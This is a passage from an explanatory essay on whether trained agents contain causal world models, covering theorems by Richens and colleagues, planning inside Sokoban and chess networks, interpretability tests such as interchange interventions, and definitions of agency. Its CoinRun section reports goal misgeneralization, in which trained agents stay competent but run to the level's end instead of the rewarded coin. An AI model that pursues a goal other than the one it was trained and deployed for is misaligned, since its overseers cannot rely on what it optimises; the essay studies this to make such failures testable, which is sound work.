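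The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a program decides each morning whether a boat should sail. Sailing scores 10 in calm weather and −10 in a storm, and staying in harbour scores 0. An outsider knows these scores but not how air pressure affects storms.

In a simulation, she tells the program that a random device will force the pressure to be low with probability q, and will otherwise force the weather to be calm. Let p be the chance of a storm when the pressure is forced low. The average score for sailing is then

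q × (10 − 20p) + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 20pq.

The program should sail when q is small and stop once q passes 1/(2p), because this average then falls below 0. The outsider raises q gradually and finds that the program switches at 0.625. So p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, which means low pressure brings a storm 80 per cent of the time.

Next she forces the pressure high and mixes this with forced storms instead of forced calm. From the new switching point she learns that high pressure brings a storm 5 per cent of the time. Since forcing the pressure changes the chance of a storm, pressure must be a cause of storms. Finally she leaves the pressure alone and finds in the same way that storms come on 20 per cent of days. The pressure must therefore be naturally low on 20 per cent of days, because (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2. She has now worked out the whole causal model from decisions about a boat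 alone.

The outsider can estimate p less exactly when the program is imperfect. If the program may lose up to half a point on average, it can switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, and the outsider can only narrow p to between 76 and 84 per cent. Richens and Everitt proved that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that the model may lack weak causal links. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

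The recovered model reaches the second rung of Pearl's ladder. It gives the chance of a storm if something forced the pressure down, but not whether yesterday's storm would still have come if the pressure had been higher. The two sealed boxes with a button and a lamp show why. An agent that bets on the lamp should place the same bets on both boxes under every intervention, so we can't tell from its bets which box it has.

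The theorem also assumes a very capable agent, one that can cope with changes to every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have still learned a causal model, though a less complete one.

### Goals that take more than one step

Sailing a boat does not change the weather, but most actions change the situation in which the next action takes place. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act step by step. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A world model, in the paper's sense, is an approximation of these probabilities.

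Some agents can pursue many different goals, including goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an outsider can work out a world model from its choices.

Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of tries. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button, after which the door must open at most r times in 10 tries, or a red button, after which the door must open more than r times. When r is 6, red succeeds 65 per cent of the time. When r is 7, green succeeds 62 per cent of the time. A robot that chooses well therefore switches from red to green at 7, from which the outsider can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the switch would come at 70, which would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

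In general, the error in the recovered chance is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here P is the true chance, n is the largest number of sub-goals in any goal the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. As n increases, the error shrinks towards zero, even for an agent that often fails. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore have accurate information about what each action does.

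Short-sighted agents are an exception. If the robot only has to open the door with its next action, and can pull either of two levers, it just needs to pick the one more likely to work. It would pull the same lever whether the chances were 90 and 60 per cent or 9 and 6 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance at such immediate goals doesn't narrow down what any of the chances might be, so a system that only has to get the next step right doesn't need a world model.

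They also tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that even an agent that sometimes acts at random must learn how its environment works, provided that its success rate stays above half of the best possible. The paper also extended the result to environments that the agent can only partly see. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, not on every one.

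Nayebi also proved that such results generally stop at the second rung. An agent can have a perfect record on these goals without having learned anything that would determine what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion. Environments in which each action has only one possible result are an exception, because learning the probabilities there means learning exactly what every action does. The box puzzle is such an environment, so a system that can correctly predict what a push will do can also work out what a different push would have done, if it has a record of the position.

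### A table of right answers

An outsider can calculate 0.7 from the robot's choice of buttons, but nothing inside the robot need stand for 0.7. The robot might use a table with eleven rows, one for each value of r from 0 to 10. The rows from 0 to 6 contain "red" and the rest contain "green". With this table the robot makes the best choice every time. Each row specifies which button to press, not how often the door opens.

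Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that their theorem shows that the agent's policy, its overall rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but under the result they proved, a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a model.

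The table still differs from a robot that represents the door. Suppose a new spring makes the door open only half the time. Someone would have to correct the table row by row, changing rows 5 and 6 from red to green. A robot that worked out each choice from a single stored value for the door's chance of opening would need only that value corrected, and all its choices would change accordingly. So if researchers can change many of a network's choices in the appropriate way by altering one internal state, this is evidence that the state represents something.

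A complete table would also be impossibly large in any realistic case. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. A network has far fewer numbers to work with than that, so it might represent how things work, or it might rely on rough heuristics that are good enough. We have to look inside the network to find out which.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

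*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle of the kind described above. In this version, the player moves around walls on an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from 250 million moves. It had no simulator of the game, and nobody had given it a procedure for planning. But its designers had let it run its internal calculation three times before each move, and had laid out its internal numbers on a grid that matched the board.

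Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these sequences when it acts. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple formulas used to predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one set of probes predicted which direction the next box to leave it would go, if any ever did. Another set predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

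The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they could hardly have learned to play Sokoban themselves. The researchers fitted them on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did much better than similar formulas given only the board, so much of the information they picked up must have come from the network's own calculations.

When the researchers combined the predictions for all the squares, they saw connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one puzzle, the path first followed an obvious route that would not have worked, and was then replaced by a longer one. In another, a box's path moved from one target to a different one. In both puzzles, the network's internal state corresponded for a while to pushes that never took place.

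By changing the internal numbers that made up a plan, Bush and colleagues could steer the network into forming and carrying out another plan. This is good evidence that the network uses these states as plans, and that the probes had not just picked up a by-product. Kay and colleagues had not done the equivalent test, which would have been to alter their rats' brain activity and see whether the rats then chose a different arm of the maze.

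The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because much of it consists of individual examples in which a bad route disappears. The network may have predicted that a box would get stuck, but a certain arrangement of walls may also suppress certain paths without any internal state representing the stuck box. The researchers also fitted the probes to pushes that the network eventually made, so when a probe indicates a path that the network later drops, we have to assume that the same internal numbers still mean the same thing.

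However, the network does better when it has extra time to calculate before moving, and it acquired this ability at the same stage of training as its plans. Extra time would help a process that forms and revises routes but would add little to a fixed set of habits. The network therefore most likely represents some routes it will not take. Nobody had evaluated those routes for it, and the score could not have done so, because it depends only on what the network did.

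### Earlier evidence from chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inner workings of the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a hand-written search through possible moves, but the researchers switched the search off. On its own, the network proposes a move after a single pass through its calculation, and it still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

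The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on the square g6. A pawn takes the knight, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is therefore good because of what happens on h4 two moves later.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the network's top move. They ran the network on both boards and copied its internal numbers for one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. When they did this for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the network choosing the right first move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the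 one where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

They also found an internal link that often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link out of about 1.5 million had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability given to the correct move from 50 to 18 per cent or less. A probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

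This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult puzzles with one clearly best line of play. But the network goes on to choose that line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it also compares other lines, which is closer to representing an alternative that never happens. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from one position to another.

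The network can represent a good line without playing it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles where the same network seems to find a good solution and then lose it. It concludes that look-ahead works normally on these puzzles, but learned habits override it.

The chess network is also a less clear case than the Sokoban one. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, but engines of Leela's type train their networks to imitate the results of a look-ahead search that programmers wrote.

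### Good at predicting, bad at alternatives

Many networks predict accurately without having to choose anything. A network that has learned to predict storms from a barometer's needle may well predict a storm when someone pushes the needle to "low". More generally, Kim (2026) states in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that learning to predict passive observations is not enough to determine what would happen under different actions, unless the learner also has causal assumptions or data from interventions.

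Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, using networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. In one test, three bodies move under gravity. The researchers change the position or speed of a body and rerun a simulator to find out what would then have happened. The network has to pick that result from a set of candidates. One network ranked the right result first only 11 per cent of the time, but 41 per cent after the researchers added a component that organises the network's internal variables into a causal diagram. Across eight pairs of networks, with and without the component, this rate roughly doubled on average.

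The component's designers reported these results, and even the improved network was wrong more often than it was right. The causal diagram may not explain all of the improvement. Where possible, the component also learns from the simulator's description of the scene, so people may have helped it simply by supplying a good set of variables.

Such failures are compatible with the theorems, which apply only to agents that already perform well under altered conditions or on long tasks. A network trained only to predict ordinary scenes meets neither requirement. Nayebi remarks that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. Whether a network represents alternatives therefore depends heavily on what its training required. The Sokoban network, for example, had to choose among pushes it could not undo.

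Language models are harder to assess. In 2024, Richens and Everitt noted that these models achieved excellent scores on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether causal reasoning produced those scores. Higher scores alone could not settle the disagreement, because a model that correctly answers that a woman would have got wet without her umbrella may have worked this out, or may have learned from thousands of similar sentences that people without umbrellas get wet.

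A 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, described by Richens and Everitt, avoids part of this problem. The researchers trained a small model of the same type as GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the model developed an internal representation of the board. When they edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when that board was unlike anything in its training. An edited board of this kind is an alternative to the game the model actually received, and the model could not have copied the right moves for it from an earlier game.

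No one can list everything that people have written about umbrellas and rain, so a model's correct answer to an everyday question about them may come from its training text. But a tester can invent a device that nobody has written about, such as a lamp that goes out when either of two buttons is pressed but not both, and ask what the lamp would have done if someone had not pressed one of the buttons. If the tester then changes one detail of the wiring that reverses the correct answer, a model that relies on how such stories usually go will tend to give the same answer as before.

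## How can one test which feature an optimised system selects for?

Changing one detail of a device's wiring distinguishes two explanations of a model's answers, because they then make different predictions. The same method can test what any optimised system selects for. Such a system is shaped by a process that keeps whatever scores better, and the test works even if nobody has stated the system's purpose.

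Suppose a fruit packer buys a second-hand sorting machine that runs a trained network and comes with no documentation. It keeps ripe apples and rejects unripe ones. In the orchard that supplied its training pictures, every ripe apple was red and every unripe one was green. The packer says the machine selects for ripeness. This claim is auditable if an outsider can run a test that could show it is false.

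To test whether an apple-sorting machine selects for ripeness, a tester first needs a specific rival claim, such as that it selects for redness. She then needs apples that have one feature without the other, such as ripe apples of a green variety and unripe apples of a variety that reddens early. Before running the machine, she should write down what each claim predicts. If the machine selects for ripeness, it will keep the ripe green apples and reject the unripe red ones. If it selects for redness, it will do the opposite. Either result would count against one of the claims. The claim that the machine selects for "quality" can't be tested until somebody defines quality, since we could call whatever it keeps good.

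She must also distinguish testing the machine from testing the training that produced it. To test the machine, she has to leave the network unchanged and vary the apples. If she retrains it on ripe green apples and it then keeps ripe apples of every colour, she has learned what training favours when redness and ripeness don't always occur together, but the machine she bought may still have selected for redness.

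### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

Natural selection has no documents. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in water, soil and the guts of mammals. According to *The cognitive cell*, a bacterium that enters a mouth immediately encounters temperatures that rise to as much as 37 degrees, and oxygen falls sharply when the bacterium reaches the gut. Warmth is therefore an early sign of low oxygen.

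Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) asked in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* whether a microbe's gene networks can exploit such regularities. *E. coli* apparently exploits them. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* summarises the finding that a sudden rise in temperature switches on genes that respond to low oxygen as well as those that respond to heat.

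Selection may have kept this link between warmth and the low-oxygen genes because low oxygen usually followed warmth. But the low-oxygen genes might also help against heat itself, or the cell might be unable to switch on one set of genes without the other. The first explanation predicts a different result from the other two in a warm environment with plenty of oxygen. Selection should preserve the response there if the low-oxygen genes help against heat, and the response should also persist if the cell cannot separate the two sets. But if the response was useful only as preparation for low oxygen, nothing would maintain it, and selection would remove it if it reduced fitness.

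Bacteria evolved in the laboratory through repeated heat shocks while oxygen stayed high, which broke the usual pairing of heat with a fall in oxygen. Their responses to heat and to low oxygen became decoupled. This counts against both rival explanations, and suggests that the low-oxygen response was useless or harmful when no fall in oxygen followed. The result is less direct evidence about the past, because it shows selection in the laboratory, and we have to infer that something similar happened over many generations in guts.

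Another difficulty is that the link in *E. coli* runs both ways, since low oxygen also switches on the heat genes. A cell with a general response to any stress would behave the same way. The pattern in domesticated yeast is clearer, because stresses typical of early fermentation make it resistant to later ones, but not the reverse. A general stress response would not explain why the order matters.

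A cell may also appear to prepare for a condition because it cannot distinguish that condition from its current one. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search for anticipation in a different bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*. Only two of 203 pairs of growth conditions gave statistically significant signs of it. In the stronger case, bacteria growing on amino acids switched on genes they would need for growing on gelatin. The researchers suspect that the bacteria cannot tell amino acids from the short amino-acid chains in gelatin. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* counts only two earlier studies that reported anticipation in *E. coli*, which is too few to assume that bacteria generally anticipate.

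### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known artificial case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that went to the end and an agent that went to the coin would do the same thing.

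The researchers then put the coin in random places, without training the networks further. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they were still competent. The researchers call this "goal misgeneralization", in which a system remains capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

The scoring rule always depended on the coin and would have rewarded one anywhere in the level, but the agents' choices depended on something else. We therefore can't tell what a trained system selects for by reading its designers' criterion, even when they have written it down exactly.

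Sometimes the criterion favours neither of the rival features. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Rewarding yellow lines doesn't determine which of these is the better substitute. The agents went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which they had to pass through the red line to reach it. Their choices therefore depended much more on colour than on shape, though nobody had intended this.

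An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit a coin on the way, so success rates can mislead without a comparison. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When researchers watched the trained agent, it moved past the coin.

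Researchers have also retrained agents with the two features separated. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents were much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. A few cases that separate the features are not always enough, however. In a maze where the target was cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on its location until it could appear across quite a large area during training.

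### Three coins in ten levels

A hypothetical trial shows how strong such evidence can be. A tester runs a trained agent on ten new levels with the coin moved, and the agent reaches the coin in three of them.

Before the trial, she worked out what each hypothesis predicts. Agents trained with coins in random places reach 90 per cent of the coins in levels like these, so "seeks the coin" predicts 90 per cent. Agents that cannot see the coin run into it 30 per cent of the time, so "goes to the end" predicts 30 per cent. The probability of three successes and seven failures, in the order in which they occurred, is:

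goes to the end: 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.00222  
seeks the coin: 0.9³ × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0000000729

The first number is about 30,500 times the second, so the results favour "goes to the end" by that factor. Someone who would have bet 1,000 to 1 on the coin before the results should now bet about 30 to 1 on the end.

The training results favoured neither hypothesis. If both hypotheses predict that the agent will reach the coin in 98 per cent of the training levels, any run of training results is equally probable under each, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, even after a million levels. Ten levels with the coin moved are therefore more informative than any amount of further success in training.

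Nine successes in ten would instead have favoured "seeks the coin" by about 2,800 to 1. Six would have favoured "goes to the end" by only about 3 to 1, and would have been surprising on either hypothesis, since the chance of exactly six is about 4 per cent if the agent goes to the end and 1 per cent if it seeks the coin. The tester should then suspect that both hypotheses are wrong. For example, the agent might turn towards a coin only when it is close.

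The calculation assumes that the ten results are independent. If the tester ran the same level ten times with an agent that always makes the same moves, the ten runs would count as one result, and a single failure favours "goes to the end" by only 7 to 1.

A more serious limitation is that the 30,000 applies only to the two hypotheses she named. The hypothesis "goes to the wall" also predicts 30 per cent, because the wall stands at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished moving right from going to the wall by making a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

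Their networks also had a critic, a second part that estimates how many points are to come. The part that chooses moves learns from these estimates during training. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images. It was much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic's estimates thus followed the wall while the agent's moves followed the direction, so what "the system" selects for depends on which part is tested.

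Another hypothesis is that the agent heads for coins but recognises one only when it is beside a wall. This could also produce three successes in ten. More behavioural tests might help, such as putting a coin beside a wall in the middle of the level. We could also look for an internal state that carries the coin's position and see what happens when we change that state.

### Swapping a state between two runs

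Bush and colleagues did something similar when they altered the plans inside a Sokoban network. Causal abstraction generalises the approach by comparing the causes and effects inside a complicated system with those in a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this method as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out which algorithms trained networks use.

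*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. For example, the answer is "yes" for two squares and two stars, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a moon. The answer is "no" for two squares and a star with a moon.

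A natural hypothesis is that a trained network first computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then whether the two results agree. We can test this in four steps.

1. We give the network two squares and two stars. Both pairs match, and it answers "yes".
2. We give it a square with a circle and a star with a moon. Neither pair matches, and it again answers "yes". We record the internal state that we think carries the result for the first pair.
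3. We run the first input again, but put the recorded state in place of the original one.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now proceed as though the first pair did not match and the second did. It should answer "no".

The fourth step makes this a demanding test because both inputs lead to "yes" when we leave the network alone, so copying a state that carried only the final answer would not produce a "no". Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

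The test can also distinguish a state that the network uses from one that merely contains information. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the same task. One part registers whether the first pair matches, so measuring it would give perfect information about that pair. But another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and only that part controls the output. If we swapped the first part's state, the circuit would still output "yes".

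In real networks, the relevant state is rarely a single neuron. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activity carries the result for the first pair, and the difference carries the result for the second. Swapping one neuron would then disturb both results. Researchers have to rotate the axes along which they measure the activity, so that each result lies along its own axis. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no group of neurons matched the algorithm's steps directly, but rotating the axes was enough to reveal those steps.

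The equivalent test for the CoinRun agent would be to find a state that encodes the coin's position and copy it from one level into another. An agent that uses the state to head for the coin should change course. If the agent kept running to the right, that would be evidence that its choices did not depend on the state, even if the state tracked the coin perfectly.

### Too many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests identify a single algorithm inside each network. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was on.

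An algorithm can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on in several ways. It can check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Or it can check whether the first is on without the second, and then whether the second is on without the first. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm.

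They also worked in the other direction, finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm's steps and the neurons. The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once.

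These networks are tiny, and the results may not carry over to large ones. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its final layers that could each perform the full layers' function. They point out that many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone who claims the network represents one thing and not another, because the explanations differ on what it represents.

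Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic problem. The rotation in the matching task is a fairly simple way of translating between a network's activity and an algorithm's steps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, we can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

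They then found that the problem arises in practice, even with networks that cannot do the task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to somebody. A language model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a sufficiently flexible translation, this algorithm passed 100 per cent of the interchange tests on language models whose internal numbers were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been using the algorithm, and it must have come from the translation, which the researchers had trained.

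Simpler translations did not do this. With a rotation-like translation, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. This is a reason to prefer simple translations, but it does not prove that networks store information simply. Sutter and colleagues say they find the conclusion intuitive but cannot justify it formally. Researchers can find whatever they are looking for if they allow any translation, but they may miss a state that a network really uses if they allow only simple ones.

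### New names and foreign money

Sutter and colleagues also tested their flexible translation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and it mostly failed. This 2025 result closely resembles the CoinRun one. The translation had fitted perfectly when the names were familiar, just as the agents had reached the coin when it was at the end of the level. In each case, changing something that should have made no difference showed that the system had not learned what it seemed to have learned.

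An audit should therefore end by testing the system on new cases. Geiger and colleagues think the flexible translations are acceptable as a minimal account of implementing an algorithm, because they allow someone to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untried situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, her earlier success was not evidence of a general ability to compare.

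Huang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of prediction successfully for language models. In one task, a model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. The researchers used only simple translations to locate the states that carried the steps of the comparison. They could then better predict whether a model would cope with an incidental change, such as a price given in Turkish lira.

A network can predict ordinary scenes well and still be wrong about altered ones, so the new cases should include changes that somebody makes. Kim recommends testing a network's model of the world by substituting actions that were absent from its training, moving objects, and asking about delayed effects.

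### Rivals that tests cannot separate

Changing the environment cannot show which of two features a system selects for if nothing can have one without the other. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles, so no picture will show whether a network that picks out triangles selects for sides or for angles. An interchange test might show this if one internal state carried the number of sides and another the number of angles. If a single state carried both, the test could not swap one number without the other, and it is doubtful that "selects for sides" and "selects for angles" would then describe different networks.

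Tests also cannot rule out every hypothesis that nobody has thought of. However many levels we test, the results will still fit the claim that an agent seeks coins except in some kind of level that no one has tried. We usually dismiss such claims as needlessly complicated, which is often sensible, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks.

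It can also be hard to tell whether a system is making a mistake or checking for a different relation. Suppose a network answers correctly about every pair of faces except one, which it treats as matching although the two faces differ. We can say that it compares faces and gets this pair wrong, or that it correctly checks for a slightly different relation that also holds between these two faces. Both descriptions predict every answer, and both can pass the same interchange tests.

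Geiger and colleagues mention two reasons for preferring the first description. It is simpler, so it may predict new cases better. And the larger system that contains the network may treat the answer as an error and correct it. If further learning makes the network reject this pair but still accept matching pairs, "compares faces" describes the behaviour the network was moving towards. If nobody trains the network again and nothing depends on its answers, only the first reason applies.

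## Does representing interventions make a system an agent?

Menzies and Price explained causes, and in effect interventions, by what a free agent could do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does the reverse and defines agents by how they respond to interventions. On its definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently.

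A firm that charges whatever price brings the most profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By this definition, the firm is an agent and the rock is not. This is agency in a thin sense, because the definition does not mention beliefs or experiences.

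### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

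going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70  
going left: (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30

The mouse does best by going right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap. They also swap if she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75 per cent of the time.

The test uses a graph with two layers. One layer contains ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The other contains a "mechanism" for each variable: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of finding cheese on each side. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding everything else except the policy fixed. If the policy changes, she draws an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

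Colder ice might change the mouse's behavior just by numbing its feet, so an arrow alone does not show that the mouse is pursuing anything. She therefore repeats the test after making the mouse's choice irrelevant, perhaps by carrying it to a random square whatever it does. If it was choosing in order to get cheese, moving the cheese should no longer affect its policy. She can also hand out cheese at random, regardless of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. The method labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal. It finds no agent in a simple chain of causes, where no mechanism responds to another.

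The proof that this method gives the right graph assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

The mouse must also be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues allow this by repeating the trial until the mouse's behaviour settles. A mouse could therefore pass by trial and error, without representing anything that did not happen. The theorems that recover a causal model from an agent's choices would not cover such a mouse, because they assume an agent that does well without practice. On this definition, a system is an agent if a certain counterfactual is true of it, whether or not the system represents one.

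### A heater that cools

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is at 17, and the room warms up. Suppose the room stays at the same temperature while the heater is off, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools. At 17 degrees the thermostat still turns the heater on, and it stays on as the room falls to 16 and then 15. The thermostat would do better to leave the heater off in a cold room and turn it on in a warm one, but it cannot change its rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

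But if the designers had known that the heater would cool, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat combined with the process that created it therefore adapts, and Kenton and colleagues count that combination as an agent. They treat trained networks the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but a policy generally stops adapting once training ends.

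The network that plays Sokoban probably represents routes that it will not take. But if pushes began to move boxes backwards, the trained network would presumably keep choosing pushes as before. It would then represent alternatives without being an agent in this sense.

A small addition would make the thermostat itself pass. Suppose we add a part that reverses the thermostat's rule whenever the room's temperature has been moving away from 20 degrees for ten minutes. After the rewiring, the room cools from 17 to 16 degrees, the part reverses the rule, and the heater goes off. From then on, the heater comes on only when the room is too warm. We could say the part's setting represents whether the heater heats or cools, since the setting can be wrong and the device relies on it. But the part responds only to how the room's temperature has actually changed, and nothing in the device represents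 how warm the room would have been if the heater had stayed off.

### Where the agent ends

In a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) forum post summarising the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who worked on the paper, replied that evolution would have given people different reflexes if their surroundings had been different, so a reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as people, which can adapt without evolving or being redesigned.

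Everitt's reply makes natural selection part of an agent. Natural selection passes the test because it would have produced different reflexes if reflexes had had different effects, though Fodor insisted that it has no goals. We can either accept that some agents have no minds or conclude that adapting in this way is not enough for agency. Everitt's distinction helps because it separates a person from a knee that jerks when a doctor taps it, but he described his thoughts about proper agents as half-developed.

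Another reader of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and that a thermostat combined with the history of its design does not seem to be one. The same reader saw no clear boundary between mechanisms and ordinary variables. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that we can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without separate mechanisms, and that the *Discovering Agents* method finds an agent only if we include them. Everitt answers that repeating a situation many times gives a natural way to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables.

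Kenton and colleagues themselves show that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and it gives correct readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, building the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

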